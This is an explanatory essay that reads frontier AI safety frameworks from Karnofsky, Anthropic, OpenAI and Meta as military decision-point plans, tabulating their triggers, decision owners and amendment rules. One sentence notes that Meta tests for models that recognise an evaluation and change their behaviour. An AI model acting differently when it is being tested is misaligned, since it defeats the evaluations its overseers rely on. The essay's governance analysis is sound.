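# If-then commitments for frontier AI, read as military decision-point plans

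## What a decision point is, and what an if-then commitment is

An if-then commitment is a rule that a developer or regulator of artificial intelligence (AI) writes in advance. If an AI model reaches a specified capability or risk, specified protections must be in place or work on the model stops. Since 2023, about a dozen AI companies have published or announced documents containing such rules. These are usually called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework.

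Military staffs write plans with a similar shape. Before an operation starts, they list the decisions the commander expects to face, the information each decision will need, and the alternative the troops will follow if the news is bad. Such plans can fail because a scout reports too late, the reserve route is blocked, or two officers each think the other has the authority to order the change. An AI company's commitment can fail in much the same ways, and the military vocabulary helps identify where. The likeness is only an analogy, though. Anthropic based its own commitments on the US government's biosafety levels, the rules laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs.

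### Decision points in military planning

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (Joint Publication 5-0, 2020 edition) defines a decision point as a point in space and time at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a specific course of action. A course of action is one candidate way of carrying out the mission. The definition covers only decisions that the commander or staff expects, so a surprise that demands a quick choice is not a decision point, even if the choice is important. The definition includes place and time because options run out, as when a column drives past a turning and can no longer take it.

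The commander identifies beforehand the information that will be critical to a timely decision at that point. The doctrinal term for this is a commander's critical information requirement. Priority intelligence requirements concern the enemy and the surroundings, such as whether a bridge is still standing. Friendly force information requirements concern the commander's own side, such as how much fuel the tanks have left. The second kind is easy to neglect because people tend to think of intelligence as information about an opponent.

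A branch is an option that planners build into the base plan for changing the force's mission or direction if a foreseen event occurs. A sequel is the operation or phase that follows the current one. Planners prepare sequels for each way the current operation or phase might end, whether in success, stalemate or defeat. Officers often tell the two apart by asking "what if?" for a branch and "what next?" for a sequel.

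Suppose a brigade has to cross a river by dawn, at 06:30. It plans to use a road bridge in the north. Its vehicles could also cross at a ford some way south, if engineers first laid a metal trackway over the mud. The two routes split at a crossroads, which the column will reach at 03:00. The ford is two hours' drive from there and the crossing takes ninety minutes, so if the column turns south at 03:00, it will be across by 06:30. If it turns south at 03:30, it will still be crossing at dawn. The decision point is therefore the crossroads at 03:00.

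The commander names two critical information requirements. The first, about the enemy, is whether there are guns on the ridge above the bridge. A patrol on the opposite hill watches that ridge and must radio in by 02:30, which leaves half an hour for the staff to check the report and for the commander to think. The second, about the brigade itself, is whether the trackway is down at the ford, which the engineer officer reports. If there are guns on the ridge, the brigade takes the branch and turns south. The sequels cover what the brigade does next. If the whole brigade gets across, it advances on the town beyond; if only part does, that part digs in and waits; if the enemy throws it back, it holds the near bank.

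Some of the hardest parts of this plan don't appear in any definition. Laying the trackway takes five hours and the column would arrive at the ford at 05:00, so the engineers have to start by midnight, three hours before the commander knows whether anyone will use the ford. If they wait for the patrol's report, the trackway won't be ready in time. The plan also has to cover what happens if the patrol doesn't report. If silence counts as "no guns", a flat battery can send the brigade over the bridge under fire, so a careful staff would write that the brigade uses the ford if no report arrives by 02:30.

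A decision point fixes when the commander will choose and what information will bear on the choice, but not the choice itself. The commander may read the patrol's report, conclude that the guns are decoys, and take the bridge anyway.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment tries to close that last gap by fixing the answer as well, usually in public. The standard account, Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives the form as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits, if necessary, to delay the model's release or further development so that the mitigations are there in time. Without this second commitment, failing to have the mitigations ready would have no consequence. Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" clause a tripwire,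 and companies often call it a capability threshold; "trigger" covers both. His example is a model that can talk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

The stated purpose of if-then commitments is to prepare for severe risks without unnecessarily slowing the technology down. The costly protections become compulsory only for a model that has the dangerous capability. Karnofsky expects the commitments to let companies try out, at small scale, rules that governments might later turn into regulation. He also expects them to give companies a roadmap, since a company that expects a dangerous capability in some number of years can work out what security and filters it must have by then.

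Karnofsky also thinks if-then commitments can win over people who disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. Someone who believes a capability is close can expect real protections soon, while someone who believes it is decades away, or will never arrive, can accept the same rule and expect to pay for little beyond the testing. This is the idea's main political strength, but it weakens when the protections take a long time to build. The engineers at the ford had to start work before the patrol reported, and a company is in the same position if its security needs a couple of years of hiring and rebuilding. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready. So the sceptic has to spend something up front, and how much depends on how long the safeguards take to build.

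Three technical terms recur in these rules. Model weights are the parameters that determine how a model generates its outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, 2025). A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or nearly do, a particular dangerous thing. A safeguard is any measure in the "then" half of the commitment, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what users send and receive, or guarding the weights against theft.

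The weights need their own protection because, as Karnofsky points out, anyone with a copy may be able to undo the refusal training, and the filters stay on the company's servers. The "then" half of his example commitment therefore has two parts. The company may release the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get dangerous help from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A company that can do neither shouldn't even keep the model.

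Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments suit risks that come as a small number of discrete catastrophes, where prevention is possible and worthwhile. They are a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, because no single moment would set off a tripwire. Military decision points have the same limit. A commander can set one for the arrival of guns on a ridge but would struggle to set one for a slow loss of morale.

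Karnofsky also doubts that voluntary promises will hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wants regulation to take over eventually. In the meantime, he accepts that a commitment may contain an escape clause, which lets the company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building something more capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has suggested wording for one. A company invoking that clause would need strong reason to think that others were going ahead with comparably dangerous models, would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk, and would tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. An escape clause gives the company back some of the freedom that the commander at the crossroads never gave up. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and through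 her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Where the commitments came from

Anthropic announced the first of these policies in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with stricter security and operating rules than the one before, and promised to pause training or hold back new models whenever it could build them but could not yet meet the rules for their level. Karnofsky had worked with METR that year to define such policies and argue for them publicly (he credits the phrase "if-then commitments" to another paper). In November 2023 the UK government put "responsible capability scaling" on the programme of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The following month OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would not release a model that still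 scored high after safeguards, and would stop developing one that still scored critical.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It named the capability levels that would call for action and listed a range of safeguards, but left the choice of safeguards for each level to case-by-case judgement. In military terms, it had its critical information requirements and several possible branches, but hadn't yet written down which report would trigger which branch. It said it would match safeguards to capability levels in a later version.

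The idea became an international pledge in May 2024, when sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul announced that they would each publish such a framework by the next summit, in Paris. In the central text, which Karnofsky reproduces, each company committed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close its models were to breaching them, and to explain how it had chosen them. It would seek input on the thresholds from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". It would also explain how it would find and apply mitigations and what it would do if a model met or passed a threshold. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

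Karnofsky's trigger is a capability, something a model either can or can't do in a test, while the Seoul threshold is a level of risk. In military terms, the first is roughly like asking a patrol whether there are guns on the ridge, and the second is like asking a brigade whether it thinks the bridge is safe enough. A capability is easier for an outsider to check. The Seoul pledge lets companies continue if they assess that the risk left after mitigation stays below the threshold. That leftover risk is closer to what people care about, but estimating it takes a longer chain of judgement, and each company makes that judgement about its own product.

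The Paris summit took place in February 2025, and the deadline seems to have prompted several companies to produce frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these documents, lists a framework from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, dated 6 February, Microsoft's first version, dated 8 February, and a draft from Elon Musk's xAI, dated 10 February. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework, more than double the number at the start of the year. Bengio and colleagues list them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The French company Mistral, which had joined the Seoul pledge, isn't on the list.

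*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also gives the number twelve, but for the companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. If these are the same twelve, then every existing framework was published or updated that year.

Most of the frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. They usually combine evaluations, capability thresholds, security for the model weights, and responses that range from restricting access to pausing development. Many of the measures are voluntary.

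Events have already tested the "if" half. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought that even the best models were not close to his tripwire. By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies followed the rule the careful staff wrote for the silent radio, acting because they could no longer show that the capability was absent, without having to show that it was present.

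The companies have kept rewriting the documents since. *Silent Revision* lists a version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework from 17 April 2026, a second version of Naver's from 7 July, and two editions of Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, from 24 February and 29 July. xAI had two drafts in February 2025, then a fuller text that August and another on 30 December. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its commitment first has to establish which version was in force on the day in question.

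## Setting out a commitment as a decision-point table

The brigade's river-crossing decision fits on one line: which crossing to use, decided at 03:00 on the patrol's report, with the ford as the alternative. An AI company's frontier safety framework can run to more than forty pages, and the matching facts about a decision may be anywhere in it or missing. A decision-point table puts these facts in one row per commitment, so gaps are easy to see.

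### How to fill in a row

The first step is to isolate one commitment, since companies often put several in one sentence. A promise neither to train nor to release a model without safeguards contains two, because training and release happen at different times and may need different safeguards.

Then write the decision that the commitment implies as a question somebody will have to answer on a particular day, such as "do we continue training?" If no question comes to mind, the sentence is probably a statement of values and doesn't need a row. The remaining columns are also questions:

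1. Owner: which person or body can declare that the model has met the trigger, and order the response?
2. Trigger: what has to be true of the model?
3. Observer: who runs the tests, and whom do they tell?
4. Timing: when do the tests run, and how much could the model change before the next one?
5. Branch: what does the company do once the model meets the trigger?
6. Exit condition: what must somebody show before the work resumes?
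7. Amendment rule: who may change the text, and does a change apply to a model already under test?

The last step is to mark each cell "stated", "implied" or "blank". A cell is stated if a reader can copy the answer out of the document. It is implied if the reader has to work out the answer and the company could plausibly object to the result. Every other cell is blank, including any that rests on a guess such as "surely the chief executive decides". Some cells get two marks because the company has answered half the question.

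### Karnofsky's expert adviser

In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky worked through a commitment about a model that could act as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and few of those would want to. He was concerned that a model could give that expertise to any determined person who asked. He wrote the example himself so that no company's commercial or legal concerns would influence it.

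Karnofsky's trigger assumes that the person asking for help has a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model reaches the tripwire when its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This is specific enough to fill in the table's trigger cell, except that Karnofsky doesn't define how much damage counts as catastrophic. He does cite Covid-19 for scale, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths.

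Karnofsky's two safeguards on release and storage cover the questions "do we release this model?" and "do we keep the weights?" He only implies an answer to "do we continue training?", adding in brackets that the commitment probably means pausing development once there are warning signs.

The pause is important, even though it appears in brackets. A developer that passed the tripwire without the safeguards would have to delete the model, since the rule forbids even storing it, and would then have nothing to resume work on. To avoid this, the developer has to stop before the model reaches the tripwire, so Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show that the capability is near. He doesn't say how near, so the timing cell is only implied.

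Anthropic's 2023 policy, which Karnofsky quotes in his notes, gave more detail on timing. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It aimed to set the tests to trip when a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the capability Anthropic feared. If a model narrowly missed tripping one test, its effective compute could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still leave a margin of about one and a half times while the evaluators worked.

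The owner and amendment cells are blank. Karnofsky offers the commitment to "a company or regulator" without naming anyone inside either. He mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to keep their boards informed, but informing a board doesn't make it the decision-maker. The blanks are reasonable in a teaching example meant for any developer, but a company that copied it into its own policy would have to fill them.

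### Other triggers for the same table

The expert adviser later became one entry in a longer list. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six capabilities that might justify a commitment:

- advising a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a top expert team of 2023;
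- raising such a state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services;
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities;
- making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, measured by the number of people who change their vote or their view for each dollar spent;
- doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or otherwise speeding up AI progress well beyond its pace in 2022–2024.

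He chose them by five criteria. Each capability had to fit a plausible story of harm, and it had to be one that might arrive fairly soon. The harm had to carry either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards had to be hard to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones without waiting for a trigger. And the description had to be precise enough to guide what he calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within a year or so.

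The limit eval helps fill in the trigger cell. Most tests are much easier than the real task, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model can do it. If a model passes even the limit eval, there is no practical way left to show that it lacks the capability, and Karnofsky says the developer should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

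For some entries on the list, the "then" is hard to specify. For persuasion, Karnofsky thinks the right response might be to restrict the model, or to let everyone use it, because restrictions would leave the tool to people willing to break them. For hacking, he suggests first studying whether the model does more for attackers or for defenders. In these rows the branch cell amounts to "find out more, then choose". A military planner would recognise that as a decision point, but it commits the company to very little.

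### Meta's promise to stop

In February 2025, Meta gave a firmer answer to the question "do we continue development?" In its *Frontier AI Framework*, it promised to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not mitigate the risk (Meta, 2025).

Meta based its triggers on threat scenarios, which describe how somebody might bring about a catastrophe. In one, a small group with little skill manages complex laboratory work. Meta classed a model as critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without that particular model. Under a strict reading, few models could meet this trigger if comparable ones were available, since people refused by one model could turn to another. Meta set no numerical pass mark because, it wrote, the science of evaluation could not yet support one. It left the judgement to expert deliberation,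 and unnamed senior decision-makers approved the result.

If a model appeared to meet the trigger, Meta would pause development, restrict access to a small number of experts, and try to reduce the risk to "moderate". It would also look for other barriers that might still prevent the catastrophe. If it found none, it would keep development paused until it had identified adequate mitigations. If it found one, it would add a new threat scenario to the framework and test the model again.

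The reasoning behind that last step is partly sound, because a catastrophe may need several difficult stages, and a model that can manage one may fail at the next. Suppose a model could guide the unskilled group through its laboratory work, but Meta's experts concluded that the group still couldn't spread what it had made. Meta would write a scenario about spreading it, the model would fail that test, and it would drop to the "high" category, where Meta could keep developing it but not release it. So the company could end the pause by rewriting the framework, without making the model any safer.

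Meta has since replaced the text. The change log in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, records that the measure for critical models changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta called the new version "more rigorous" a day later in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

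With the three texts side by side, the table is easier to read turned on its side:

| Column | Karnofsky's example | Meta, 2025 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Implied: do we continue training? | Stated: do we continue development? | Stated: do we continue development? |
| Owner | Blank | Implied: senior decision-makers, unnamed | Stated: Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
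| Trigger | Stated, with numbers | Stated, without numbers: the model uniquely enables a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stated, with some numbers: further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Observer | Implied: the developer's own testers, perhaps with auditors | Stated: Meta's teams, with outside experts where appropriate | Stated: Meta's teams, with outside experts where appropriate |
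| Timing | Implied: at the first warning signs | Stated for tests (first checkpoint, usually again near the end of training); blank for the decision | Stated for tests (usually near the end of training); blank for the decision |
| Branch | Implied: pause | Stated: pause, restrict access, seek mitigations or further barriers | Stated: continue only with validated safeguards |
| Exit condition | Stated: both safeguards in place | Stated: adequate mitigations, or a new barrier written into the framework | Stated: safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
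| Amendment rule | Blank | Stated that Meta will update; blank on who approves | Stated: at least yearly, confirmed by the two named officers and published with reasons |

Karnofsky left out the people, which anyone adapting his example would notice. In 2025, Meta left out who could change the rule, a more serious gap because changing the rule was one of the ways out of the pause. Meta also promised to protect a critical model's weights only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", but attached no such condition to the less dangerous "high" category. The 2026 text has the same inconsistency.

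Meta's claim of greater rigour has some basis. "Substantially contribute" is a lower bar than "uniquely enable", so more models should meet the trigger. The cyber test now has a numerical threshold. If a model solves three-quarters of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and holds back the planned deployment until it has run harder tests. The promise to stop is now implied rather than stated, because a company that may continue only with validated safeguards has to stop without them. But Meta's summary of the thresholds uses the vaguer condition that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels".

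Meta also gives an example of a criterion for releasing a model that is risky in biology. On a test of dangerous questions, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under typical attempts to get round its safeguards. Meta has several other criteria and says it may raise this one. A model could meet it while giving unsafe answers to 60 per cent of those attempts, which falls well short of Karnofsky's standard that a determined person would reliably fail to get such answers.

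On this count, the 2026 framework has the fullest row of the three and the weakest headline promise. A full row is good evidence that a company has thought about how it will make the decision, but little evidence of what it will decide.

### Where the comparison fails

That result points to the main flaw in reading commitments as military plans. A decision point leaves the commander's choice open, as Byerly notes in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* (2013). By that standard, a firm commitment looks like a poor plan, because it has a single branch and no room to act on late news. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework fits the standard better. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols". The decision owner can choose between two branches, but outsiders can't tell beforehand which one the company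 will take. Anyone using the table on a promise should note in the branch cell how many responses remain open, and treat each extra one as making the promise weaker.

Plans and promises also differ in their audience. A commander who changes a plan sends an order down one chain of command, and few people outside it had relied on the old version. A company addresses its promise to rivals, governments and the public. When Anthropic dropped some of its earlier commitments in February 2026, Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always kept the ability to revise its policy. A reader replied that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation on the subject, had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. These accounts can both be true. A clear amendment rule is good practice in a plan, so the table gives Anthropic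 credit for having one, but it has no place to record the trust lost through the change. For a promise, the amendment cell also needs to cover who was relying on the old text and what notice they had.

An AI company's commitment also comes under different pressures from a military plan. The Company Leader's *Commander's Decisions* (2020), written for army officers, warns that a plan built around one enemy action puts the unit at risk when the enemy does the opposite, and forces the commander to make hasty changes mid-fight. AI companies do face some opponents who react, such as people trying to defeat a model's filters, and Meta tests for models that can recognise an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. But much of the strain on a commitment comes from competitors, and from what the company itself would lose by admitting that its model has met the trigger. The patrol on the hill has every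 reason to report the guns, since its own brigade will be under fire from them. Military planners therefore ask whether the observer can see the trigger, and hardly ever whether the observer would prefer not to report it. A commitment could pass that test even if its observer would lose money by reporting, so the owner and observer cells should record what each would lose by confirming that the trigger has been met.

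### Binding in advance or keeping the choice

The best argument for binding in advance is the pressure the company will face when the decision falls due. By then it has spent heavily on the model, rivals may be about to release theirs, and the people deciding have the most to lose from stopping. Karnofsky's doubts about voluntary promises led him to argue for regulation, but they are also a reason to make the decision before the commercial opportunity is in sight. A firm rule gives the safety and security teams a strong claim on the budget, because the company can't proceed without their work. It also preserves the compromise between people worried about AI risks and people sceptical of them, because the worried side accepts the rule expecting it to constrain the company, and can't expect that if the company keeps its discretion.

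Karnofsky has also helped to make the case for discretion. He led the drafting of Anthropic's 2026 policy, and according to Zvi Mowshowitz's critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, sets out the company's reasons. If Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. Outsiders could then be misled about the risk. The science is also immature. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many tests and safeguards could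 look ill-conceived after another year or two, and a company bound to a badly drawn tripwire might stop for no good reason, or continue despite a danger that the tripwire didn't cover.

The argument about rivals supports an escape clause more clearly than it supports general discretion. An escape clause with strict conditions lets a company respond to a reckless competitor and keeps the rule in force the rest of the time. General discretion is better only if the clause would apply almost all the time, which is close to what Anthropic claims about the present competition.

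The argument about incentives is harder to answer, because a company that suffers for reporting bad news will tend to find less of it. But that argument depends on the company being both observer and decision owner. If an outside body ran the tests and declared the result, the company would gain much less by keeping quiet, and a binding rule could work. Karnofsky's 2024 paper ties the long-run success of these commitments partly to the emergence of qualified external auditors.

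## Who makes the decision, and who may change the rule

At the crossroads, one commander decides whether the column turns south. The engineer officer can report that the trackway is down, the staff can argue for the ford, and a general further back can overrule them all, but everyone in the column knows who gives the order. AI companies spread the equivalent decision over several people and committees. This is reasonable, since few outsiders would want one executive to judge alone whether a profitable model is safe. But the more people share the decision, the easier it is for each to assume that somebody else will stop the work.

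### Filling in the owner column

The owner cell usually needs more than one name. It should record who recommends, who decides, who can overrule the decision, who must be told about it, and whether anyone outside the company has a vote. Job titles and named committees count, but "the company" doesn't. The cell is "stated" if the framework settles who prevails when the adviser opposes a release and the decider favours it.

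At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises and a tier the company calls Leadership decides. The group is a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff send it a report on the capabilities of each model the framework covers, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group considers a second report, on safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI calls these options "decision points", but a military planner would call them staff recommendations. Leadership can approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), oversees major releases.

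This arrangement has the advantage that the group makes its finding about the model before Leadership weighs the drawbacks of a delay. OpenAI also promises to document the finding and the reasoning, so there would be a record if an executive overruled the group. But OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group therefore starts weighing disruption against risk before Leadership does, like a staff officer who takes on part of the commander's decision.

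It has since become harder to tell which decisions reach these bodies. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. It added that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open whether either step is ever required. A blog post doesn't amend a framework, but OpenAI was already preparing a new version of its framework in August, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anyone filling in OpenAI's row should therefore write the framework's date beside the owner.

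Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, in-house specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, and their duties include checking major contracts against it and ruling on what it means. Anthropic has not written down what happens if the two disagree.

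Once they have decided, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic designed to be independent of the company's financial interests. Usually neither body has to approve the decision. But both must approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This gives people outside the management a veto, but only if someone first judges that the argument about rivals played "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about the policy, and is also one of the two people whose decision would then need approval.

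A Risk Report also covers many models. Anthropic can deploy a new model internally between reports and explain the decision in the next one. If it determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | In-house specialists, through the draft Risk Report | Safety Advisory Group |
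| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership |
| Board's part | Hears the decision; must approve when the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Safety and Security Committee oversees |
| Must hear | The Trust; at least 200 employees, who see the full report; the public, with redactions | The public, for major releases; employees who ask, in summary |
| Outsiders | The Trust votes when the board does; reviewers only comment | Experts give opinions, which the group treats as evidence |
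| Changes the text | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Trust | Safety Advisory Group may recommend updates |

Meta's 2026 framework names two officers, so it comes closer to having a single commander. Readers know exactly whom to blame, but those two officers can also rewrite the rule that constrains them.

### Filling in the amendment column

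The amendment cell should list separately who proposes a change and who approves it, and record how much notice outsiders get. Anthropic names both the proposers and the approver. It promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no notice. It doesn't say whether a change applies to a model already under test.

The Trust has less power over changes to the policy than over decisions made under it. It can block a Risk Report that relies on rivals' behaviour, but Anthropic's board need only consult the Trust before changing the policy, so the board could in principle remove that veto without the Trust's consent. This is less of a concern if the Trust controls the board, and in 2023 Anthropic expected the Trust to elect a majority of directors within four years.

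Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. Many of the changes were small, and some tightened the rules. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Other changes loosened a rule at about the time it began to constrain the company. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, it applied its stricter security standard for the first time and also narrowed it, dropping the requirement to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

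Anthropic gave reasonable explanations for both changes. It said that the short interval had forced teams to run frequent tests when they should have been improving them. It also said that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees who stole the model would hardly affect that danger. A commander who learned something similar during an operation would be foolish to ignore it. But an outsider can't tell whether a company changed a rule because it learned something or because it found the rule too burdensome. It helps to record in the amendment cell both the date of the change and the date when the company first had reason to think the old rule would constrain it.

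It also helps to check which document contains a commitment, because a company could keep it in one and drop it from another. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the baseline requirements of Californian and European law, overlaps with its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a similar compliance document.

### How Anthropic replaced its promise to pause

Anthropic's largest amendment to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced the original promise to pause, which Anthropic had summed up in October 2024 as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The old promise allowed some flexibility. Under the May 2025 version, if a model turned out to need stricter safeguards that weren't ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.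 But it had to reach that level whatever its rivals were doing.

Version 3 makes the promise to delay depend on those competitors. In the July 2026 text, the promise applies to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If competitors are close behind, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make such an argument, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their protections.

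Anthropic has made no promise to delay if a competitor is close and careless. It described a world like this as its main reason for the change, and thought it "likely enough" to prepare for. Nor has it promised to delay if it doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it admits will often be the case. The escape clause METR suggested in the early days of these policies put the burden the other way round, keeping a company stopped unless it had strong reason to think that others were going ahead. In military terms, a unit with no news of the others would hold its position under METR's clause but could advance under Anthropic's policy.

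The definition of "highly capable" also matters, because a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but couldn't do the work of Anthropic's researchers doesn't trigger either promise to delay. For the more familiar chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing safeguards. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover and remains free to do so, which is a useful freedom but one that every company has without a written policy.

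In return, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. In its Risk Reports, it must acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models are equally risky. If it goes ahead partly because of those rivals, it must also explain what it knows about their safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

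In its post announcing version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

1. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out before such studies finished.
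2. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
3. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It said this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

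The first reason does little to justify dropping a pause. By Anthropic's own account, it had handled the ambiguity by putting the stricter safeguards in place anyway, at reasonable cost. The ambiguity did spoil its hope of using its findings to persuade other companies and governments to act. The third reason is the important one, but it is odd, because under a rule of "no safeguards, no model", a company that finds the safeguards impossible has to stop. Anthropic had come to believe that stopping alone would leave the world less safe. That may be right, but it is a change of mind about what the company should do, and the difficulty of the safeguards only made Anthropic confront the question.

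Karnofsky defended the change in similar terms. There had been much less political will than he had hoped to slow AI down as far as safety required. Some of the hopes behind these policies now looked untenable to him, though he didn't think the matter was completely settled. He thought the lack of political will counted even more against those who had campaigned for an immediate pause. He argued that testing for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards to the results had at least changed how companies behave and given lawmakers something to build on. He also thought a worldwide pause in 2023 would have been a mistake on its merits, because it would have averted almost no catastrophic risk and researchers would have lost years of useful work on real systems.

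One critic replied that the comparison should be with what the same people could have done instead of spending years on company policies and the tests that went with them. They could have told lawmakers directly about the danger, and he saw more movement behind blunter measures such as legal liability and moratoriums on data centres. Karnofsky answered that recent laws in California and Europe contain elements of the company policies. They disagreed about whether the old promise had been worth making, but neither argued that it would have produced a pause in 2026.

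Others objected to the broken promise itself. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the new policy among his reasons to doubt Anthropic, saying it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by citing costly choices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the choices had been costly. But a record of good decisions gives outsiders a reason to trust the decision owner, whereas the old commitment was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

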